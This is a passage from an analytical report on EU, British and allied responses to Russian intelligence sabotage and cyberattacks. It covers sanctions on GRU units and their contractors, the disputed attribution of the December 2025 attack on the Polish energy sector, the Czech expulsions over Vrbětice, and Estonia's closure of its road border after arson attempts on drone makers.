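The regime also applies only to Russia. When ministers created the cyber regime, they stated that listing a hacker did not amount to blaming a state. Under the 2024 criteria, however, the conduct must form part of "actions or policies by the Government of the Russian Federation". A government that votes for a listing therefore accepts that the Russian state was behind the conduct, although it does not formally find that Russia broke international law. This ties the sanction much more closely to public attribution and gives a government reluctant to accuse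 Moscow more reason to object. One objection can block a listing, because the Council must still act unanimously.

### The widening of May 2025

On 20 May 2025 the Council of the EU broadened the definitions in its sanctions regime and added three kinds of measure. The regime now covered "non-physical" violence and manipulation of information that was not coordinated. The new text referred to conduct "attributable to" the Russian government instead of actions "by" it.

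The first new measure allows the Council to list a ship, an aircraft, a building, a port or the physical parts of a communications network. People and companies in the EU may then not do business involving the listed object. The Council can list an object if someone has used it for Russian sabotage, spying or the transport of weapons, for example, or if a listed person owns, charters or operates it. An ordinary asset freeze covers what a listed person owns or controls. Under the new measure, officials may be able to act against a ship used for sabotage without first establishing who really owns it.

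The second measure bans dealings with foreign banks and cryptocurrency firms that help finance destabilising activities, and with companies that provide technical or operational help. The third suspends broadcasters. The Council must name the targets of each measure.

The power to list objects works better against ships than servers. On the day it widened the regime, the Council listed the owner of the Melkart-5, a Russian fishing vessel that had repeatedly crossed a Norwegian undersea cable just before the cable suffered severe damage. A ship remains recognisable even if its owner sells it to a front company, but a GRU hacker can abandon a rented server long before ministers from 27 countries agree to list it. The power would be more useful against a data centre that served Russian hackers for years.

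### Hackers and arsonists on the EU lists

In December 2024 the Council listed 16 people and three organisations under the new regime, according to Infosecurity Magazine. One of the organisations was Unit 29155. In its published reasons the Council accused the unit of coups, assassinations, bombings and cyberattacks, but named no specific incident. When it listed Unit 74455 in 2020, it cited NotPetya and the Ukrainian power cuts. General reasons would be harder to defend in court, though a covert military unit is unlikely to sue.

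The Council also listed Major General Andrey Averyanov, whom it identified as the unit's commander. Its reasons concern Africa, where it said he was in charge of Russian military operations after the death of Yevgeny Prigozhin, the founder of the Wagner mercenary group. It mentioned a gold mine in Mali but no attack in Europe. If the sanction was meant to discourage sabotage in Europe, the Council would have sent him a clearer message by saying so.

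The most specific sabotage accusations are against three other GRU officers. Colonel Denis Smolyaninov allegedly recruited saboteurs through social media and led a special department for sabotage in Western countries. His subordinate Vladimir Lipchenko allegedly recruited someone to set fire to the Museum of the Occupation in Riga with Molotov cocktails. Yuriy Sizov allegedly gave orders to recruit agents to attack a hypermarket in Kyiv, and recorded a video on installing a bomb in a shop of the same chain near Moscow. The Council placed Sizov in military unit 92154 and did not assign the other two to Unit 29155, so measures against Unit 29155 alone would miss part of the GRU's sabotage.

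In January 2025 the Council used the older cyber regime to sanction three of the unit's hackers, the officers Denisov, Korchagin and Vitaly Shevchenko, over the 2020 attacks on Estonia. Infosecurity Magazine's *EU Sanctions Three Russians For 2020 Cyber-Attack on Estonia* described the operation as espionage, and the Council of the EU's *Council Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/173* (2025) based the listings on the theft of sensitive data, not damage. American prosecutors had already charged two of the three over WhisperGate, but the Council did not mention it. Korchagin and Shevchenko turned 23 in September 2020, while Denisov, their alleged commander, was 40 that year.

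On 15 December 2025, the EU sanctioned the other three lieutenants in the American case, this time under its hybrid-threats regime. RBC-Ukraine's *EU sanctions pro-Kremlin figures* named them alongside members of a pro-Kremlin discussion club and several propagandists. The stated reasons included malware that caused "significant damage to Ukraine’s systems", according to the Kyiv Post's *Europe Targets Kremlin Disinformation, Cyber Networks in New Sanctions Push*. The wording suggests that this malware was WhisperGate. If so, the EU sanctioned the officers 47 months after the wiper attack and 15 months after American prosecutors published their names.

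The Council added 12 people and two organisations that day, according to the Sanctions Monitoring Board's *Council Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/2568* (2025). European Pravda's *EU expands sanctions against Russia due to hybrid and cyber threats* (2025) put the new total at 59 people and 17 organisations. Membership of the same hacking team was no guide to which list an officer would join, or when:

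| Officer of Unit 29155 | US charges | UK sanctions | EU listing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yuriy Denisov | September 2024 | July 2025 | January 2025, cyber |
| Nikolay Korchagin | September 2024 | July 2025 | January 2025, cyber |
| Vladislav Borovkov | September 2024 | July 2025 | December 2025, hybrid threats |
| Denis Denisenko | September 2024 | December 2025 | December 2025, hybrid threats |
| Dmitriy Goloshubov | September 2024 | December 2025 | December 2025, hybrid threats |
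| Vitaly Shevchenko | Not in this case | July 2025 | January 2025, cyber |

Stigal, the civilian who denies the American charges, appears in neither of Britain's 2025 announcements of GRU sanctions.

### Britain's 18 officers

On 18 July 2025 Britain announced sanctions on "three GRU units and 18 of their military intelligence officers". Unit 29155 was the only unit newly sanctioned. The UK Government's *UK sanctions Russian spies at the heart of Putin’s malicious regime* lists Units 26165 and 74455 as existing designations on which officials had "brought new evidence to light".

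Ministers cited Unit 26165's reconnaissance before the strike on the Mariupol theatre as one reason. Another was that some of the unit's officers had targeted a device belonging to Yulia Skripal with X-Agent spyware in 2013, five years before the GRU poisoned her and her father, Sergei. The government also cited cyberattacks supporting the war in Ukraine and the targeting of British media, telecommunications and energy infrastructure.

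American prosecutors had already charged 13 of the 18 people on the British list. One was Viktor Netyksho, the former commander of Unit 26165, whom they had charged almost exactly seven years earlier. The list also included Evgenii Serebriakov, the reported head of Unit 74455. These men had been publicly exposed long before, so the British action mainly added financial restrictions. It revealed more about the other five, although the EU had named one of them, Shevchenko, that January.

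### The Sturgess inquiry and the whole GRU

Dawn Sturgess died in 2018 after coming into contact with a discarded bottle of Novichok, the nerve agent the GRU had used against the Skripals four months earlier. On 4 December 2025, a public inquiry led by Lord Hughes, a former judge, found in its final report that Vladimir Putin had authorised the operation against Sergei Skripal. According to the Jersey Evening Post's *UK sanctions GRU after Putin found morally responsible for Novichok death* (2025), the inquiry concluded that Putin had been "astonishingly reckless" and bore "moral responsibility" for Sturgess's death.

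The UK government sanctioned the entire GRU and 11 of its officers on the day the inquiry published its report. It also summoned the Russian ambassador and demanded an end to Russia's hostile activity, according to the UK Government's *UK cracks down on Russian intelligence agency authorised by Putin*. Ministers said the inquiry had confirmed what they had long believed about the poisoning, so they did not need its report to identify the GRU. They could have imposed the sanctions years earlier, but the report's publication gave them a political occasion to do so.

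Eight of the 11 were cyber officers. According to The Record's *UK sanctions Russia's GRU agency and cyber spies*, no Western government had previously sanctioned or charged three of them, Anatoliy Istomin, Igor Bochka and Aleksey Umets, in public. The remaining three of the 11 were Smolyaninov, Lipchenko and Sizov, whom the EU had sanctioned almost a year earlier. The law firm Mayer Brown (2025) recorded these three and the GRU itself under Britain's sanctions regime for Russia.

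### What the wider designation adds

The United States sanctioned the whole GRU in December 2016, nine years before Britain did, and the GRU released NotPetya six months later. The case for Britain's similar measure therefore rests mostly on its legal effects rather than deterrence.

The designation freezes any British assets the GRU owns and makes it a crime to provide the service with funds, goods or services. Earlier listings had done this only for particular units and people. Knowingly supplying another part of the GRU, such as Sizov's Unit 92154, would not in itself have breached those listings, although other restrictions on trade with Russia might have applied. The wider designation closes that gap and prevents the GRU from escaping the sanctions by moving work to a new unit or changing a unit's number.

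Designating the whole GRU also simplifies the evidence needed. Investigators often identify the service before they identify the unit. In the WhisperGate case, Britain blamed the GRU more than two years before it publicly blamed Unit 29155. In such a case, officials can now treat a customer who works for the GRU as sanctioned without first establishing his unit. The Record reported that the designation also gives the British state more legal powers to disrupt GRU operations, but did not specify which powers.

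The practical gains are smaller. The GRU is unlikely to hold much money in Britain under its own name, and its officers can still deceive suppliers with false identities. Sanctioning an organisation also does not impose a travel ban on everyone who works there, so Britain still has to name individual officers to bar them from the country. It was still listing senior GRU leaders in July 2026.

Britain's sanctions on the whole GRU have another drawback as a deterrent, because ministers can no longer threaten to impose them after the next act of sabotage. By December 2025 ministers had already imposed them in response to a poisoning more than seven years old. They can still sanction more people and suppliers, or offer to lift the designation if the GRU changes its conduct.

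## Poland's energy attack and the joint sanctions of 2026

On 29 December 2025, 25 days after Britain sanctioned the whole GRU, attackers tried to disable wind farms, power plants and a manufacturer's computers in Poland. The security company ESET initially linked the attack to Sandworm, the GRU's Unit 74455, which suggested that the GRU had ignored the sanctions. Polish investigators then matched the attackers' servers to a different group, and on 13 July 2026 Britain and the EU blamed the FSB's Centre 16. The same day, they announced their first parallel cyber sanctions, which targeted GRU officers, contractors, criminals and propagandists but did not include anyone from Centre 16.

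### The attack of 29 December

The main account of the attacks is the *Energy Sector Incident Report* by CERT Polska, Poland's national computer emergency team, which compared them to deliberate arson. The attacks came during snowstorms and low temperatures, shortly before New Year's Eve.

The attackers entered at least 30 wind and solar farms through devices that combine a firewall with remote access for maintenance staff. At every affected farm, this access was open to the internet and did not require a second proof of identity. Much of the equipment inside still had the manufacturer's default password. The attackers loaded corrupted software onto some controllers, which then restarted endlessly, and deleted the files on others. They also changed the passwords on communication devices and gave them unreachable network addresses, which would slow repairs. The grid operators lost contact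 with the farms and could not control them remotely, but the farms kept producing power.

The largest target was a heat and power plant that supplies heat to nearly half a million customers. Somebody had explored its network, especially the industrial controls, between March and July 2025 and copied its database of user accounts and passwords. CERT Polska could not prove that the same attackers returned in December. On 29 December, attackers tried to spread a wiper, which researchers named DynoWiper, to computers across the plant's network. ESET's security software blocked it. The attackers changed the program and tried twice more that afternoon, and ESET's *DynoWiper update* says these attempts probably failed too.

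At the manufacturer, the attackers used another wiper, LazyWiper. CERT Polska thinks a language model probably wrote most of it, partly because the comments in the code made no sense. Its method of overwriting files was meant to save time but was slower than overwriting them completely.

CERT Polska revealed a fourth target only in August 2026. At about 7 a.m. on the day of the attack, a steam turbine stopped at a smaller heat and power plant serving about 50,000 residents. Maintenance was under way, and the plant's managers first assumed a contractor had made a mistake. According to CERT Polska's *Follow-Up Analysis of the 29 December 2025 Energy Sector Incident*, the attackers had already hacked a wind farm and used a mobile router there to enter a private mobile network that a grid operator used to communicate with equipment at many sites. The network let any device contact any other,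 and the attackers found on it a controller at the heat and power plant that still had its default password.

The attackers spent a week exploring the plant's systems. On 29 December they switched its industrial controllers to stop mode and locked them with a password, which shut down the turbine and a water treatment system. Staff began restoring the controllers from backups while the attackers were still in the network. The attack interrupted production but not customers' heat or electricity, so the usual description of it as having interrupted nothing is only partly true. CERT Polska's *Follow-Up Report of the December 2025 Energy Sector Incident* (2026) describes the attack as the first known real-world one through a private mobile network, and warns that many other countries configure such networks the same way.

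The UK government said the failed attack could have left 500,000 people without electricity. It did not explain the figure, which is hard to reconcile with the Polish findings. CERT Polska reported that the large plant supplied heat to nearly half a million customers, and that losing all 30 farms at once would not have destabilised the grid.

### Sandworm or Centre 16

ESET (2026) attributed the attack to Sandworm on 23 January, with medium confidence. The Hacker News (2026) reported that Dragos, an industrial security company, reached a similar conclusion with moderate confidence. CERT Polska published its report on 30 January and pointed instead to a group that Cisco calls Static Tundra and other companies call Berserk Bear or Dragonfly.

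The two sides had studied different evidence. ESET mainly compared malicious programs. DynoWiper resembled ZOV, a wiper found at a Ukrainian financial institution in November 2025, which ESET attributed to Sandworm with high confidence. Both programs skipped certain folders and treated small and large files differently to save time. Sandworm often spreads malware through Group Policy, a Windows feature for changing settings on many computers at once, and the attackers spread DynoWiper the same way. Their script worked much like the one used with ZOV, but the two scripts' code was not closely related.

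ESET added that Sandworm often attacks energy companies and had spied on Polish ones for a decade. It also knew of no other recently active group that had used wipers in the EU. It noted, as evidence against its conclusion, that Sandworm had usually hidden its work in Poland, either by spying quietly or by disguising sabotage as ransomware.

CERT Polska mainly compared infrastructure. The attackers had worked through hacked servers and Cisco routers. Using network traffic records, CERT Polska found more hacked devices with almost identical characteristics, and the communication between them largely matched what Cisco and the FBI had published about Static Tundra. The Polish team also examined the programs and agreed that DynoWiper had some similarities to Sandworm's wipers, but considered these too general for an attribution.

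| | ESET | CERT Polska |
|---|---|---|
| Group named | Sandworm | Static Tundra |
| Service usually linked to the group | GRU, Unit 74455 | FSB, Centre 16 |
| Main evidence | Similar wipers and methods of spreading them | Overlapping servers and hacked routers |
| Stated confidence | Medium | No level given |
| Part of the attack covered | The wiper only | Break-in, data theft and delivery of the wiper |
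| What it left open | Another group may have prepared the access | Sandworm may have taken part |

CERT Polska's evidence is stronger because it covers more of the operation. Other hackers can copy a technique that security companies have publicly described, and the Olympic Destroyer case had already shown Russian officers imitating somebody else's malware. ESET's argument that nobody else was using wipers in the EU also does not account for a group doing so for the first time. If CERT Polska is right, Static Tundra was such a group, since nobody had publicly tied it to a destructive operation before.

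The Polish evidence has limits too. Two groups can hack the same router, and CERT Polska identified a hacking group without itself naming the FSB. Others have linked the group to the FSB's Centre 16, including the FBI, which had warned in August 2025 about the group's attacks on network devices.

Both accounts could be partly right if an FSB group broke in and the GRU supplied or ran the wiper. ESET raised the possibility of such a partnership, and had seen another group, UAC-0099, break into Ukrainian targets in 2025 and pass them to Sandworm. But CERT Polska found that the attackers also used the overlapping infrastructure to deliver the wiper. They used one hacked server both to log in to several victims' networks and to run DynoWiper directly. A simple handover would therefore not explain the evidence, because the GRU's hackers would also have had to work through the other group's servers.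 CERT Polska still did not rule out that Sandworm played some part.

On 13 July, Britain and the EU agreed with the Polish findings about the group and named the service behind it. The British announcement did not explain how officials had reached this conclusion or whether they had ruled out help from the GRU. The French Foreign Ministry's parallel *Statement of attribution to Russia of malicious cyber activities targeting France* accused Centre 16 of trying to sabotage Polish water treatment as well as energy. According to OCCRP, French services also identified a subdivision, Unit 61240, as responsible for break-ins in France since 2010. The governments may have had intelligence that ESET and CERT Polska did not have, but outsiders cannot check it.

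In August 2026, a month after the official statements, Infosecurity Magazine's *Russian-Linked Hackers Accessed Polish Power Plant OT Network Through Private APN* still repeated the first attribution, describing the wiper attack as attributed to Sandworm.

### The risks of answering too soon

ESET's finding came only a week before CERT Polska's, but a government eager to respond could have acted in that week. It had a plausible culprit with a long record of attacking power grids, and it could have built on existing sanctions against Unit 74455.

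If the unit was not responsible, new measures against it would have weakened deterrence. A GRU commander who is punished whether or not his officers attack Poland has less reason to restrain them. Centre 16 would have learned that it could sabotage a power plant and leave the GRU to take the blame. The mistake would have been worse if the response had been a cyber operation against the GRU's computers, because issuing a correction would not have undone it.

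A public error would also have helped Russia dismiss better-founded accusations, because Russian officials could have quoted a Polish state body against Poland's allies. Network defenders use attributions to decide which traces to look for, so some would have searched for Sandworm's tools and missed hacked routers that matched Static Tundra's.

Governments did not have to stay silent until July. They could have blamed Russia in January without naming a service. Both services belong to the Russian state, so the statement would have been correct whichever one was responsible. Britain's first statement on NotPetya was similarly general. Defence does not have to wait for attribution either. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre warned British utilities about the Polish attack early in 2026, when, as Computer Weekly reported, some had attributed it to the FSB and others to the GRU.

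The governments took six and a half months to respond officially, longer than after the 2019 attack on Georgia but less than for most other responses since 2015. The harm caused by the delay is hard to judge because the sanctions did not target the unit the governments blamed.

### Two lists, eight names in common

The EU sanctioned nine people and four organisations on 13 July, in what the EEAS called its largest cyber package. Britain sanctioned 23 people and one company. Each acted under its own laws, and only seven people and one company appear on both lists.

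| Type of target | Both | EU only | Britain only |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRU officers and associates | Ivan Kasyanenko, Roman Puntus, Evgeniy Bashev | None | Vyacheslav Stafeyev, Ivan Senin, Aleksandr Shepelev, Dmitriy Voronov, Sultan Omarov |
| GRU contractor | Impuls | None | None |
| Self-described hacktivists | Yuliya Pankratova, Denis Degtyarenko | Z-Pentest | None |
| Lumma Stealer | Maksim Voronin, Maksim Gordienko | None | Marat Zhurkin |
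| Ransomware and criminal hosting | None | Vitaly Kovalev, Alexander Volosovik, Media Land, ML.Cloud | None |
| Propaganda | None | None | Ten people behind Rybar |

(Vitaly Kovalev, a senior figure in the Trickbot and Conti criminal operations, is not Anatoliy Kovalev of Unit 74455.)

The British list named higher-ranking GRU officers. Stafeyev is a major-general, and ministers said that he, Senin and Kasyanenko directed the service's cyber and hybrid operations. The other officers and associates belonged to or worked with Unit 29155. Britain used its cyber regime for 14 of the 24 targets and its Russia regime for the ten people behind Rybar, a media company supported by the Russian state. Besides financial and travel restrictions, the measures against the Rybar staff require social media companies and app stores to take reasonable steps to keep the staff's content from users in Britain.

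Britain published little about what each officer had done. CIMA's *Financial Sanctions* (2026), a notice from the Cayman Islands' financial regulator, reproduces the official reasons. The reasons given for Stafeyev are a legal formula about supporting or planning cyber activity, with no operation, victim or date. The Council of the EU gave more detail about Unit 29155. It accused Puntus of organising the unit's attacks and recruiting its hackers, and Bashev of controlling a server called "Aegon". It also mentioned WhisperGate and attacks on transport in EU countries.

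The governments announced the sanctions alongside their statements on Poland, but the published reasons for the sanctions concern other operations. If the sanctions were meant to discourage another attack on Poland's energy system, they targeted the wrong service.

### Contractors, hacktivists and thieves

Much of the July package concerned people who help Russia's intelligence services without being career officers. The EEAS described them as operating under Russia's "instruction, direction or control, or in support of its strategic objectives". The first part follows the international law rule on when a state is responsible for the acts of private individuals. The second part is much broader and could include a criminal whose business merely happens to suit Moscow. Governments can sanction such a person, but they would need more evidence to hold Russia responsible for what he did.

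Impuls was the closest to the GRU. Its address is a flat in Rostov-on-Don, in southern Russia, and its owner, Bashev, is a member of Unit 29155. The Council said the company had no formal connection to the state, which let the unit arrange payments, servers and dealings with outside hackers through an ordinary business.

Pankratova and Degtyarenko worked for Cyber Army of Russia Reborn, a group that presented itself as patriotic volunteers. The Council linked the group to Unit 74455 and listed both at the same street address in Orsk, near the border with Kazakhstan. Pankratova also founded Z-Pentest, which attacked a Danish water utility in December 2024.

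The Lumma Stealer case is different because the developers sold access to their malware, which copies passwords, browser data and cryptocurrency wallets from infected computers. Britain said that Russia had used passwords stolen this way for spying. The Council mentioned espionage in its reasons for listing Voronin and Gordienko but did not say that either man worked for Russia. The three men on the British list were between 21 and 24 years old.

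Sanctions are likely to hurt such people more than they hurt serving officers. An officer's pay and career depend on the Russian state. A malware seller has to find his own customers, many of them abroad, and must turn cryptocurrency into money he can spend. Buyers may also avoid a seller whom the police have identified. A hosting company needs equipment, internet addresses and connections to other networks, and its suppliers can see that it is on a sanctions list. A travel ban also matters more to a 21-year-old with criminal earnings than to a colonel whose employer already restricts his travel.

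British financial sanctions also apply in offshore centres such as the Cayman Islands, where the regulator ordered firms to check for and freeze any accounts held by the people on the list. A GRU officer is unlikely to have such an account, though a successful cybercriminal might.

Losing a proxy can also hurt the GRU. The GRU uses outsiders because they have skills, stolen passwords or servers that it would otherwise have to build or buy, and because they make its part in an operation easier to deny. Once governments have published the connection, the proxy is less useful for denying the GRU's involvement.

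The argument has weaknesses. Impuls was little more than a legal shell, and Bashev could register another company in days. People who lose foreign income may come to depend more heavily on the Russian state. Criminal businesses also recover from action much more direct than a sanctions listing. In May 2025 the US Justice Department and Microsoft seized internet domains that Lumma Stealer relied on, but Britain's National Crime Agency still counted at least 2,100 British victims in the six months before the July 2026 sanctions.

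An arrest does more than any of these measures, and proxies are easier to arrest than GRU officers. In 2025 the United States obtained the extradition of Victoria Dubranova, a Ukrainian woman accused of supporting the groups Cyber Army of Russia Reborn and NoName057(16). She pleaded not guilty. None of the GRU officers charged since 2018 is publicly known to have appeared in an American court.

### The November listing

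On 16 November 2026 the EU added NoName057(16) to its cyber sanctions list. The group is best known for flooding websites with traffic until they stop responding, and it recruits volunteers who lend their computers to the attacks. These attacks rarely cause lasting damage. But the Council had written in July that Z-Pentest, which targets energy and water systems, drew its members from both NoName057(16) and Cyber Army of Russia Reborn.

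The listing should not count as another measure against the GRU. When American prosecutors charged Dubranova, they said the GRU had created Cyber Army of Russia Reborn, but they linked NoName057(16) to a Russian state-backed centre that monitors young people online.

A loose online group has no headquarters to seize and probably no bank account in its own name, so the sanctions may be more useful against its supporters within the EU, who can no longer legally send it money. That could discourage a casual volunteer in Spain or Germany, but it will matter much less to the organisers in Russia.

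### What the United States joined

The United States had no announced part in the sanctions of 13 July. Neither the British government nor the EEAS mentioned an American measure, and the EEAS named only Britain as acting in parallel. Washington gave some diplomatic support through NATO, though. The North Atlantic Council, the alliance's main decision-making body, responded to the measures soon afterwards, according to the Kyiv Independent's *EU imposes sanctions against Russian cyber war complex*. The council acts by consensus, so the United States must at least have accepted its statement. The Polish government's *Statement on Russian malicious activities in cyberspace* (2026) described the NATO and EU statements as a joint condemnation of Russia by allies.

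The US had already sanctioned several of the targets. The US Treasury sanctioned Pankratova and Degtyarenko in July 2024, two years before Britain and the EU did. In November 2025 the US, Britain and Australia jointly sanctioned Media Land and its owner, Volosovik, which helps to explain why neither was among Britain's new targets in July 2026. The EU sanctioned them after both the US and Britain had.

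American agencies also continued other work against Russian hackers in 2025. In May, they joined the advisory on Unit 26165's spying on aid to Ukraine and seized the Lumma Stealer domains. In August, the FBI published its warning about Centre 16. The charges over Cyber Army of Russia Reborn and NoName057(16) became public in December, eleven months before the EU listed the latter.

The United States is not publicly known to have matched Britain's sanctions against GRU officers in July and December 2025. Earlier American sanctions and charges narrowed that gap. The gap matters more for private suppliers, because a contractor sanctioned only by Britain and the EU may still be able to trade in dollars and rent servers from American companies.

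## Expulsions and border closures after physical sabotage: Czechia and Estonia

Sanctions and criminal charges mostly apply to people in Russia, but a government can also act on its own territory by expelling intelligence officers who work there as diplomats or by closing its border. Czechia expelled such officers in April 2021, after blaming Unit 29155 for explosions that had killed two people. Estonia closed its border in December 2026, after an attempt to burn down a drone factory. Its security service said the GRU had ordered the attack.

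### The explosions at Vrbětice

On 16 October 2014 an ammunition depot exploded near the Czech village of Vrbětice, killing two employees of Imex Group, the arms company that rented it. A second depot on the same site blew up on 3 December. For years the public explanation was careless handling.

On 17 April 2021 the prime minister, Andrej Babiš, said the authorities had good grounds to suspect officers of Unit 29155. Police published photographs of two men who had been in Czechia from 11 to 16 October 2014. The men had travelled as Alexander Petrov and Ruslan Boshirov, the names the Salisbury suspects later used, and had carried Moldovan and Tajik passports in other names. Bellingcat identified them as the GRU officers Alexander Mishkin and Anatoliy Chepiga. Journalists described an email asking Imex Group to admit two visitors under the names in the Moldovan and Tajik passports. They also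 traced Andrey Averyanov, the unit's commander, to central Europe in the week of the men's visit.

This evidence connected the men to the site, and there was no innocent explanation for their presence, but it did not show them entering a depot or planting a bomb. President Miloš Zeman noted this a week later and said an accident was still possible. The likely motive was to stop arms deliveries. The depots held goods belonging to Emilian Gebrev, a Bulgarian arms dealer who nearly died of poisoning in Sofia six months after the first explosion.

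### Eighteen expulsions and a smaller embassy

Babiš's government expelled 18 Russian embassy employees, whom it identified as GRU and SVR officers. It did not accuse them of causing the explosions. Embassy staff, unlike the four men caught in The Hague, have immunity from prosecution, so expulsion was the strongest measure available.

Russia answered the next day by expelling 20 Czech embassy employees, which left the much smaller Czech mission in Moscow barely able to work. When Russia refused Prague's demand to let them return, the Czech government limited the Russian embassy to the size of its own in Moscow, forcing about 60 more people to leave by the end of May. Russia then put Czechia on a list of "unfriendly" states, alongside the United States, and restricted how many local people the Czech embassy could hire.

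The limit on embassy staff probably did more than the expulsions to hinder Russian intelligence work. A country can replace an expelled officer, and the host may need months to work out who the newcomer is. When an embassy has only a few posts, each intelligence officer takes the place of someone who could issue visas or do ordinary diplomacy. Counter-intelligence also has fewer people to watch. Because the Russian mission had been several times larger than the Czech one, Russia lost more posts when the numbers were made equal.

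Neither measure would have stopped the men suspected of the attack, who came on false passports and left within a week. Embassy officers can support such a visit by finding local helpers, passing on money or studying a target. The Czech government published no evidence that the 18 had done so at Vrbětice.

Police shelved the criminal case in April 2024 because the suspects were in Russia, which would not cooperate. They concluded that GRU officers had carried out the attack to keep weapons from reaching areas where the Russian army was operating. This finding strengthened the 2021 attribution, but no court has tested it.

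### The attacks on Milrem and Threod

Both Estonian targets were private technology companies whose products Ukraine uses in the war. Milrem Robotics makes unmanned ground vehicles. Its majority owner is EDGE, a defence group from the United Arab Emirates, according to Moise (2026) in *Estonia acuză Rusia pentru incendiul de la Milrem Robotics*. Threod Systems makes drones. Its revenue grew from €2.97 million in 2021 to €47.18 million in 2025, according to The Insider's analysis of company records in *Estonia foils second attempted attack on drone manufacturer supplying Ukraine* (2026).

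In the early hours of 15 August 2026, a fire broke out at a building Milrem used in Tallinn. Daily Baltic's *Estonia's security service says Russia ordered Milrem arson* (2026) reported that Latvian authorities detained three Latvian citizens within days and handed them over to Estonia in September. The company's chief executive said the fire had not affected production or deliveries to Ukraine. On 29 September, Estonia's Internal Security Service (KAPO) blamed Russia's "special services", without naming the GRU. The foreign ministry summoned Russia's chargé d'affaires, and the Kremlin denied involvement.

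The attack on Threod took place at about 3 a.m. on 14 November. According to UNN's *An attempt was made to set fire to the building*, the attackers tried to break windows and pour flammable liquid inside to cause a fire and an explosion. A security guard and the company's other precautions stopped them. The Irish Times reported no damage, but KAPO's director, Margo Palloson, said the building was visibly damaged and that production continued as before.

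Police detained eight residents of Latvia, and prosecutors asked a court to keep five of them in custody. Latvia's security service searched nine places and found explosives, ammunition and fireworks. Palloson said on 15 November that counter-intelligence had confirmed that the GRU coordinated the attack.

| | Vrbětice | Milrem Robotics | Threod Systems |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attack | October and December 2014 | 15 August 2026 | 14 November 2026 |
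| Who the government blamed | GRU, Unit 29155 | Russian special services | GRU, no unit named |
| Time from attack to attribution | 78 months | 45 days | 1 day |
| Suspects detained | None | 3 | 8 |
| Main response | Expulsions and a smaller Russian embassy | Russian diplomat summoned | Road border closed |

Recruiting local people makes sabotage easier to investigate. The suspects at Vrbětice were trained officers who had gone home before anyone was looking for them. The suspects in the Estonian cases lived in a neighbouring EU country, where police could question them and search their homes. Police may also be able to use their phones and payments to trace whoever hired them.

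Even so, KAPO named the GRU within a day and did not publish its evidence. Catching a man with flammable liquid does not show who paid him. Prosecutor General Astrid Asi was more cautious than Palloson, calling the attack a "contract crime" and saying the evidence so far supported the theory that Russian special services were behind it. KAPO may have intercepted messages or been watching the plot beforehand. The Polish energy case is a reason for some caution about naming a particular Russian service so quickly, though KAPO was relying on counter-intelligence rather than malware comparisons.

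### How Estonia closed the road border

Estonia had little left to gain from expulsions. In early 2023 it had already made Russia cut its embassy staff to match Estonia's in Moscow, after which each country sent the other's ambassador home. Its remaining option was to tighten the border, which it had been restricting in stages. Night closures at the two south-eastern crossings, Luhamaa and Koidula, began on 24 February 2026, according to the Estonian Tax and Customs Board's *Estonia closes night-time traffic at the Luhamaa and Koidula road border crossings* (2026).

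In July the interior ministry proposed keeping the main crossings open only from 7 a.m. to 7 p.m. indefinitely. According to Dagens PS's *Estland stänger gränsen mot Ryssland 1 december*, the interior minister, Igor Taro, said that no threat assessment at the time justified closing the border completely. Four months later, the day after the attack on Threod, the government announced that it would close the road border completely. It adopted the formal order on 20 November.

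Border guards shut the gates at 7 p.m. on 30 November and did not reopen them the next morning, according to *Estonia closes land border crossing points with Russia* (2026), a report by Estonia's public broadcaster, ERR. The closure order covers people and vehicles at all five road crossings. It has no end date, but ministers will review it after six months. Rail freight continues, partly because factories in north-eastern Estonia depend on Russian raw materials. This exemption spares Estonian industry some of the cost of the closure, but it also leaves Russia some of its trade.

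Someone tried to attack Threod again at about 2 a.m. on 30 November, but a guard stopped him before he could break a window. This was 17 hours before the gates shut, although The Insider's headline places it after the closure, so the attempt is not evidence that the closure failed. KAPO had not established a Russian role. If Russia did order the attack, the announcement of the closure two weeks earlier had not deterred it. KAPO spokeswoman Marta Tuul rejected the idea that the attempt was revenge for the closure and said in ERR's *Another attack attempt targets Estonia's Threod Systems* that Russian services tend to try again when they fail.

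### A message with an unclear condition

Ministers hoped the closure would change Russia's behaviour as well as improve security. The prime minister, Kristen Michal, said it would send a clear message that attacks on Estonia's defence industry were unacceptable. But on the day the government adopted the order, the foreign minister, Margus Tsahkna, said the decision was not connected to the latest suspected attack, according to Daily Baltic's *Estonia to suspend road crossings with Russia from December 1* (2026). He later called the attack the "trigger" but said the main reason was Russia's attacks on Europe as a whole.

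A broader justification may be easier to defend in Estonia, since it does not rest on one unfinished investigation. It is worse for deterrence, because a GRU commander cannot tell which act brought the penalty or what he must stop doing to have it lifted. Tsahkna said the border would stay closed "until the threat is gone". A more specific condition would have suited the closure well, because the closure is easy to reverse. Xinhua's *Estonia closes road border crossings with Russia* (2026) reports that the head of the Narva crossing said it could technically reopen within a day. Indicting or publicly naming an officer gives a government much less to offer in return for restraint.

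Russia's response was mostly verbal. Foreign ministry spokeswoman Maria Zakharova accused Estonia of lowering a new "Iron Curtain", and deputy foreign minister Alexander Grushko called the closure political madness and said Russia would account for Estonia's actions in its military planning. In early December Zakharova promised unspecified countermeasures, according to Fakti.bg's *Moscow Preparing Measures Following Closure of Border with Estonia*. Estonian ministers said they were ready for Russia to retaliate or to steer migrants towards their border. Russia had answered the Czech expulsions within a day, but expulsions are easy to copy, and Estonia had already stopped the traffic that Russia could have blocked.

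### What closing the border removes

A border crossing gives an intelligence service regular access to people it might recruit. If someone visits relatives in Russia every month, Russian officials can question him at each crossing, search his phone, or threaten to keep him from his family. Michal said that Russian services "exploit border crossings to exert influence over people" (IBTimes UK, *NATO Member Estonia To Close Road Crossings With Russia*, 2026). Estonian officials also believe that Russian officers cross the border themselves to recruit, according to Grossman's *‘We must prepare for our dangerous neighbour’*. Tsahkna said the closure would also make it harder to evade sanctions.

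These benefits are plausible but only partly related to the attack on Threod. Russia's border guard belongs to the FSB, so ending these encounters probably hampers that service more than the GRU. The suspects in both Estonian cases also came from Latvia. Travellers can still enter Russia by road from Latvia and normally face no passport checks between Latvia and Estonia, so someone recruited in Riga could visit Russia and then drive to Tallinn without going near Narva.

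KAPO's Tuul said that closing the border "does not prevent this type of sabotage", because Russian services hide their involvement and choose people who can travel easily both within Europe's passport-free area and to Russia. The closure is easier to justify as a way to reduce other kinds of Russian activity and impose a visible penalty than as a measure that would have kept the arsonists away from Threod.

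### What it costs Estonia

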